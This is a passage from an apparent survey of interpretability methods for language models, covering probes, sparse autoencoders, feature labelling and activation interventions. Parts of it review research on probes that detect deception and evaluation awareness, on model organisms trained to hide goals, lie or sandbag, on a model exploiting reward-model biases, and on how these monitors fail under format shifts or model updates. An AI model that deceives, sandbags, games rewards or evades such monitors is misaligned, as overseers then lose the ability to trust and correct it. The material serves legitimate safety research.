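In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for grammar.

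Researchers still use control tasks, often to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

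A good score on new examples, backed by a suitable control, is evidence that a linear rule can predict the label from activations like those in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and takes high selectivity, meaning much better accuracy on the real labels than on random ones, to indicate that the representation encodes the property. But randomizing the labels removes their link to anything correlated with the property, as well as to the property itself. If the layout of the prompt correlates with the property, a probe that reads only the layout will also beat a random-label control.

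### Correlates of the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reasons differently about deductive, inductive and abductive problems. They took 250 problems of each kind and trained a probe on Qwen3-14B, an open model. At layer 32 of 40, the probe told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy on held-out examples. But each kind came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have done equally well by recognising the benchmark. One benchmark had two answer options while the others had four, and all three differed in vocabulary and subject.

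Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything a linear rule could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the entire original result, but this step can't show that. Each benchmark in their dataset corresponds to one kind of reasoning, so removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had three separate ways of reasoning. The experiment does establish that no probe trained on those 750 problems can distinguish between format and kind of reasoning as explanations for the original result.

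To separate the effects of format and label, a researcher has to vary them independently. Devbunova (2026) did this for evaluation awareness in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the two sets matched for length, and had another model rewrite ordinary users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to rigid layout, not style.

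Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which both classes appeared in both formats, and the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. But the second probe could have succeeded by telling one collection of text from another, the same shortcut available to the reasoning probe. Its informal "test" examples were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which need not contain any hint of a test, and its real-use examples all came from one collection of users' chats. Both of Devbunova's probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use.

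Matching the prompts more closely helps narrow down what a probe detects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, with the same style, length and topic, but one frames it as a user's request and the other as an evaluation, such as by mentioning a benchmark. Such a probe is unlikely to be detecting format, but it could still be responding to words about testing.

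### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read the right property from a part of the activation that the model does not use. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, deliberately produced a clear case by continuing to train Pythia-160M, a small open model, with an added objective. The objective rewarded activations from which a linear classifier could tell which of 64 chosen words had appeared recently. Newly trained probes detected those words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model trained without the extra objective. But patching the activations at the probed layer barely changed the model's behaviour.

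The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues took apart is a more typical case, because nobody had planted the information. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even while the model was under instruction to answer deceptively. They used an SAE with 16,384 features. If feature *i* has the direction *d*ᵢ and is active with strength *f*ᵢ, the probe's weighted sum is approximately

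*w*·*h* ≈ *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe. They also ranked them using gradients, which estimate how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would shift if a feature became slightly stronger. These two rankings barely overlapped. The effect of removing features depended on how the researchers chose them.

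| Removed from the activation | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18% |
| 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 18% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | under 1% |

The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is stronger than these results support. Removing the probe's direction switched 18% of the answers, so the model did rely on it to some extent. The probe's weights alone did not reliably identify the features that matter, because a feature can align closely with the probe but seldom be active. Taking activity into account nearly triples the effect.

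Removing the features mostly made the model less likely to answer "True". In a run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This pattern also fits poorly with the idea of a truth signal whose removal would restore or destroy honesty. These results come from one layer of one model, and other layers may behave differently.

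A further problem with justifying an audit verdict by a probe's most heavily weighted features is that these depend partly on the penalty placed on large weights in training. Tiwari and colleagues trained several logistic probes on the same data, varying only this penalty. Every probe reached at least 98% accuracy on its training data. But of all the features that ranked in the top 30 for either an unpenalised probe or the most heavily penalised one, only 7% ranked in the top 30 for both.

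### When the model changes

A probe's weights apply to positions in one model's activation space, and further training can rearrange that space. Suppose an update swaps the first two entries of every activation in the three-number example. The activation (2, 1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1), and *z* drops from 0.5 to −2.5. The probe now indicates real use, although the model still holds the same information.

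Dingeto measured this kind of drift in small models. Probes fell to nearly chance performance within 1,500 further steps of training. An affine map, like the one at the end of an NLA's reconstructor, was enough to repair them:

*h*_old ≈ *A* *h*_new + *c*.

To find *A* and *c*, the researcher runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits the map to the pairs of activations, about 7,000 in this case. The texts don't need labels. The researcher then applies the old probe to the translated activations. Doing so restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, including those where the second model came from a separate training run. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the space.

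The repair works only if the information is still there. An affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so if a newly trained linear probe fails on the updated model, no such map can help. Dingeto also found that newly trained probes lost most of their advantage within 250 steps after the extra objective for the 64 words was dropped.

Larger models drift too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of safety probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and put the models through routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Across all updates, their AUROC dropped by that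 much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes of whether a model would refuse. In a follow-up test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A company that fine-tunes a monitored model should therefore retest its probes each time, and keep the old version of the model in case it has to fit a map between the two.

### Deception probes in new settings

A probe may be used on data that differs from its training data, even when the model stays the same. Deception probes nearly always face this problem, because nobody has a large collection of real lies told by dangerous models. Researchers train the probes on lies they arranged and hope that the learned direction also detects real ones.

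A probe's success on a new subject is weak evidence that it has learned the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But all the lies followed the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

Probes have more trouble detecting new kinds of lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases from the Liars' Bench benchmark in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the lies and honest answers well,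 but it detected none of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

Good rankings on this dataset can also mislead. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks whether the reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions derived from having the model play deceptive and honest characters did no better in this comparison than random directions could.

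Another direction did better. They built it by asking the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and writing the same denial into its reply each time. The difference of means separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. This direction seems to track whether the model knows the answer, so it detects lies only when the reply is a denial. Even that interpretation is uncertain, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

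The training data may often contain the information a probe needs to transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, a probe did nearly as well on a new dataset as one trained on that dataset. It is difficult to choose those components without labels from the new setting. When a language model chose them by reading the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, it closed 78% of the gap to the best choice on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

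Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, report the most discouraging test of transfer. They trained 13 model organisms with hidden behaviours that the models acknowledged in their private reasoning but denied in their answers. They tested the Apollo probe and a new probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when asked whether it has just lied. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. On lies that researchers had prompted, the median was 0.85 for the Apollo probe and 0.81 for the new one. On the trained liars, the figures were 0.52 and 0.65. The AUROC there was 0.75 for both, so the probes' rankings still held some information that was lost when the thresholds were applied.

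More varied training data can improve on this considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To score a response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies, and took the difference between the probe's scores. In simulated office and coding work where an agent had a secret side task, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions. On eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.908.

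That last figure is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline, the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" after the same question. These gave a median of 0.913, so the probe added nothing to them on this test. The probe was also a small transformer that read many tokens and six layers at once, rather than a linear probe. Averaged linear probes came close to it on most large models, but on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they scored 0.89 on the secret side tasks, against 0.98 for the transformer. A larger probe can be a better monitor without showing whether the model represents deception along any single direction.

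### The category in the labels

To train a probe for lies, researchers must first decide which examples are lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the context clearly contradicts it, if the model gives a different answer once the pressure to lie is removed, or if the model must have learned otherwise in training. Nearly all their training examples meet the first condition. They don't count statements that are true but misleading, so the probe is not trained to detect deception by careful selection of facts.

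Probes for evaluation awareness differ even more, because three different distinctions go by that name. Devbunova labelled prompts by the collection they came from. The prompts in each of the 16 matched pairs differ in how they frame the task. In an example from the 2025 work, the two classes differ only in whether the assistant answers yes or no when asked if it knows it is being evaluated. Each of these probes will give a score to any activation, including one from a soup recipe, and none can show that the network sorts conversations in some other way.

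Researchers can also explain a probe's low score by questioning the labels. One of the eight models with hidden goals had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal when it denied it, so the denials might not have been lies. This argument has some support, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. But if researchers can always attribute a low score to wrong labels, the experiment no longer tests the probe. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which researchers can certify that a model organism is lying only if they can already detect its lies in at least one setting.

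## What do sparse dictionary features show, and who names them?

A linear probe can only test for a category that a researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from unlabelled activations, so an auditor can find something that nobody thought to look for. A person or a language model names the directions afterwards, and this separate step introduces its own errors.

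### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more properties than an activation has entries, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few properties are present at once. An SAE tries to recover these directions. In the standard design, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder first computes a strength for every feature,

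*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),

where *W*_enc is a matrix of learned weights, *b*_enc is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*_dec.

Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term measures how far the sum is from the original activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two.

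Suppose an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and receives the activation (1.2, 1.6). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for the first solution and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the second, so training favours the second. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too low. Reducing the third direction's strength from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the total loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

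Now suppose the first direction stands for French and the second for legal language. The model may represent a French contract as a combination of the two, but the SAE will activate a single feature for French contracts because that gives a lower loss. The loss has no term for meaning, so, as Šekrst and Geld point out, it would be just as low if nobody could interpret any of the directions.

### How features get their names

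A large SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they applied it to single neurons. They collected passages in which a neuron of GPT-2 was active, showed them to GPT-4 with the neuron's activity on each token, and asked for a short description. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on each token of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. If the real values on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0 and the predictions are 0, 2, 8 and 2, the correlation is 0.96.

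Researchers later applied the method to SAE features and added two tests that need less compute. In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Bills and colleagues also warned that the score does not show whether a label captures what a neuron responds to or only a correlate. If every mathematical text in the sample is in English, "mathematics" and "English mathematical prose" will predict the same activity and get the same score. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels more strictly, checking whether each neuron was active on all and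 only the texts that its label implied, and whether changing the neuron changed the model's handling of the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal support.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature label that holds only for the kind of text used to write it. The feature, from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, was labeled "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase. The feature is closer to a detector of an English expression than of the concept its label names. Another feature, labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", identified places in Italy with an AUROC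 of 0.989.

### Newer tests of labels

The scores can mislead. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software marked more tokens in passages where the feature was inactive (3.6 on average) than in passages where it was active (1.9). A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the label. Chen had to supply this rule with the number of marks in the inactive passages. A second rule, which inferred that number from the marks in each run, was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features (0.902 versus 0.844).

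These results show that a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a label, because it can be achieved without using any label. They don't show that the language models' scores were inflated, since the models did not appear to be following the mark count. To test labels more fairly, Chen took 49 features, used passages cut at random points, and compared each real label with a shuffled one. The correlation between predicted and real activity averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but much less than the usual scores suggest. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports experiments in which the settings of the scoring software affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. That is a reason to be careful with published rankings of features or SAEs, although Chen did not find that they were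 wrong.

A label can also be accurate without identifying the feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. Of these, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The count overstates the problem for an auditor working at one layer, because it pools two models and many layers, where repeated labels are expected. But ten features labelled "she" all came from one place in one model. McCann proposes testing a label on passages that activate the feature but not its closest neighbour, and on passages that activate the neighbour but not the feature. A label that fits both equally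 well would score about 0.5.

Comparing neighbours can also reveal faults in the features. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels were accurate, and only a side-by-side comparison showed that the boundary between the two features was arbitrary. In the experts' results, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and most of the rest had no coherent pattern to describe. These percentages are rough because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the other 16,000 or so with much lower accuracy.

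Most labels describe only what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an AI agent that also examines how the feature affects the model's output. Two researchers rated the agent's interpretations of 40 features, and the agent's own pass-or-fail scores matched one researcher's on 38 features and the other's on 37. The agent and the researchers largely agreed on which interpretations seem plausible, but a plausible interpretation can still be wrong.

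A labelled feature therefore combines a measurement with a verbal claim. Suppose a feature labelled "safety evaluations" has a strength of 4.2 on the transcript of a simulated fraud. The strength is a fact about the activation and this particular SAE. An auditor can check it by measuring how well the SAE reconstructs that activation and by looking for a similar feature in a separately trained SAE. Checking the label requires other tests, such as whether the feature responds to school exams, news articles about AI testing, or evaluations written in another language. Neither kind of check shows that the model uses the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats that as a separate claim with its own tests.

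### What a dictionary misses

No one knows the true list of features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from a list they made up. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some much more common than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none.

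Real activations may have more structure than random directions, so these percentages might not carry over. The bias towards common features is still a serious problem for safety work, because the states an auditor most wants to find may be rare in the text used to train the SAE. The absence of a deception feature is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent deception.

The choice of an SAE's training text matters in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text and used it to study a model taught to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting them. In earlier work, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text described those biases and failed with one whose text did not. Such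 an SAE may therefore work partly as an elaborate way of searching its own training data.

Dictionaries also divide concepts inconsistently. A larger SAE may split one feature into several. In a related fault called absorption, a feature that seems to track a concept fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, and another feature activates instead, as with "state". McCann cites two studies in which nearly identical training procedures produced different sets of features. When a researcher reports that a model "has a feature for" something, the report therefore partly describes the SAE. *C²R* (2026) describes a change to training that reduces splitting and absorption. The change left label scores about the same, which suggests that those scores don't measure either fault well.

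### Random controls and simple probes

If an SAE finds a model's real features, it should do clearly better than one whose directions are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random starting values, or keeping them close to those values, and training the rest. On real activations, the restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
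|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these controls is less random than it sounds, because each direction could change during training as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction of length 1 could therefore have a learned component of length 0.6, which is a lot in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. The results are better evidence against the tests than against the features, and Korznikov and colleagues mainly use them that way.

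*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related control, which trains the SAE normally but on a language model with random weights. Label scores were again similar to those for a trained model, probably because even a random model gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can learn features for particular words, which are easy to label. A good label score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

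Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, predicting a yes-or-no property in each of 113 datasets. They trained probes on the strengths of the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set with SAE probes added. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered performance on new examples, on average, and gave no meaningful benefit when training data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and usually when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

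An earlier report by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the probes use every token in the prompt. SAE probes then outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

### The case for sparse features

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs have least to offer in probing with labelled data, because a probe can use the labels directly. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which property to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues do not regard their results as a wholesale critique of SAEs, and they note that a probe finds one direction while an SAE breaks an activation into many parts that a researcher can examine separately.

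Their own work includes a good example of discovery. They were studying a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar. It often conflicted with the official labels, and many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a vote among three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than probes trained on the faulty labels, perhaps because it was learned without them. The SAE prompted the researchers to look for labelling errors, but it was not strictly necessary, since logistic regression could also pick out suspicious sentences once they knew to look.

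SAEs also take far less compute than verbalizers to run on every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect SAEs to be less able to invent information, because they apply simple operations to the activation. This advantage applies only to the feature strengths, since a language model writes the labels and can get them wrong. SAEs can also help test other evidence. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, used one to decompose their truth probe.

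### Answers that must pass through concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to combine the flexibility of a verbalizer with the transparency of a sparse dictionary. Their system answers questions about an activation, but all its information about the activation has to pass through a short list of concepts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the encoder computes

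*h*′ = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),

where TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 concept strengths and sets the rest to zero, and *W*_emb turns the result back into a vector. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, receives this vector and a question. The encoder never sees the question, so it cannot tailor its list of concepts to a suggested answer.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The target model processes 32 tokens, the encoder takes the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the target model's assumptions about a user, such as marital status.

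The system had mixed results. In one test, prompts tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting the request as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful content in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. With another kind of trick, removing the concept list and giving the decoder the full activation more than tripled its success. The version without the list was also the best at revealing that the target model had copied an answer from a secret hint. An auditor who wants answers traceable to a few concepts may therefore have to accept that the list sometimes omits important information.

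Tracing an answer also depends on the concepts' labels. Huang and colleagues gave the target model 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence, since a separate process wrote the labels. But the decoder reads those same concepts, so we should expect some agreement. The label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the 48 cases include many where the decoder did not mention liability. It would help to know how often the concept is active when the model refuses for some other reason, or does not refuse at all.

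A second example has better support. The target model often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts for dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Other researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. Their experiment changed the model itself, so it did not depend on the decoder or the labels.

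Huang and colleagues trained an encoder to help a decoder answer questions, but its features were not the easiest for people to read. When they added known concepts to the target model's activations, a standard SAE's labels matched those concepts more often than their encoder's labels did. However, a decoder trained on the standard SAE's features answered questions poorly.

### Do decoded sentences agree with features?

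Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the SAE features active on an activation supported the claims in their NLA's description of it. They report generally strong agreement but consider it hard to measure precisely, because the NLA's claims are often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description that named the wrong Korean king, so this agreement is better evidence for a description's theme than for its details.

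Agreement between the NLA and the SAE doesn't show that the model uses the information, since both only read the same activation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a similar problem with three methods for estimating how much each SAE feature influences a prediction. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but poorly matched the measured effects of changing the features.

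Researchers could adapt Chen's comparison with shuffled labels to make the agreement between NLAs and SAEs more informative. They could compare each description with the features from its own activation, then with features from another activation in the same document. If the second set supports the description almost as often, the agreement mostly reflects the document's subject. A much lower rate would show that the two methods had found something specific to the first activation.

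## What do interventions add, and when do they mislead?

Verbalizers, probes and sparse features all read an activation without changing it, so all three can indicate the same state even if the model never uses it. Experimenters can find out whether the state matters, and test claims about what it does, by altering the activation and observing the output. In the best-known experiments, the output has mostly changed as predicted, but an altered model can also produce the expected output for a reason other than the one proposed.

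### Patching, ablation and steering

In patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with landmarks. The experimenter stores an activation while the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substitutes it for the model's own activation during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part that was replaced probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

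An experimenter can also patch a single direction. If *v* has length 1, and *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations from the two runs, the patched activation is

*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*v*·*h*_A − *v*·*h*_B) *v*.

This moves *h*_B along *v* until its score matches that of *h*_A, and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Ablation sets the score to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*) *v*.

Steering adds a push in some direction Δ, often the difference between activations from two kinds of text. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use, the push is a fraction α of the activation's own length:

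*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

The invented activations used earlier, (5, 0) for "Paris is in France" and (1, 1) for "Paris is in Spain", score 3.0 and 1.4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Patching that direction from the true statement into the false one gives (1.96, 2.28), which scores 3.0. Ablating it from the false statement gives (0.16, −0.12), which scores 0. Steering the false statement with α = 0.5 raises its score to about 2.1.

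An intervention supports a description when the description predicts the result and could have been wrong. Suppose a verbalizer describes a state as the model deciding to soften bad news. Ablating the state should then make bad news blunter and leave good news unchanged. If the model starts writing nonsense, the experiment shows only that the state matters for something. Šekrst and Geld value interventions because the test does not depend on the explanation. The model's output can contradict a description regardless of who wrote it.

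### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that is easier to read. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of the small neural networks in Haiku's layers using 30 million sparse features. For each prompt, they added error terms to make up for what the transcoder missed, and copied Haiku's attention patterns as fixed values. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, dropped the weak links, and grouped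 related features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features for naming a capital, and both groups activate "say Austin" features. They also found evidence of a shortcut working alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original strength.

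| Suppressed features | What happened in Haiku |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" features barely changed |
| "Say a capital" | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |

Lindsey and colleagues then used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the suppression results, because damage to a memorised link between Dallas and Austin might have produced almost any answer but would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California. They had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the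 effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Šekrst and Geld regard this case as the best available standard but point out that it relies on a substitute, the transcoder. Researchers accept a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's, even though two mechanisms can produce matching outputs in different ways. The intervention reduces this problem because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento", but some of the problem remains because the features the experimenters changed belong to the transcoder.

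Some of the internal checks are also weaker than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that changes in features before that layer agree with the direct effects in the graph. They therefore treat the model's final output as the most important evidence. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successes to publish. The Dallas case shows that Haiku can reason in two steps without writing them down, but not how often it does so.

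### How to test a sentence

An attribution graph takes a lot of work for every prompt. Setting up an intervention with an NLA takes less work, because its reconstructor can turn an edited description into a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method in the couplet experiment described earlier to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and their edit also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They added the resulting Δ only at the line break, in the layer they had trained the NLA on.

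"Rabbit" disappeared from the endings at α = 0.5 and above. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and it produced some odd lines, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit evidently did not give the model a complete alternative plan.

They also tried a stricter test, direct patching, which replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, although the earlier test had worked there. It did consistently produce "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Patching may have failed on Opus because the plan matters more at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too poor.

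The push may have succeeded simply because the edited description contained the word "mouse", which could have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Results from Haiku are evidence against this explanation for planned words in general. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", the final word changed if they did so at the line break but not at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a new planned word made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time, often with a new sentence leading up to it.

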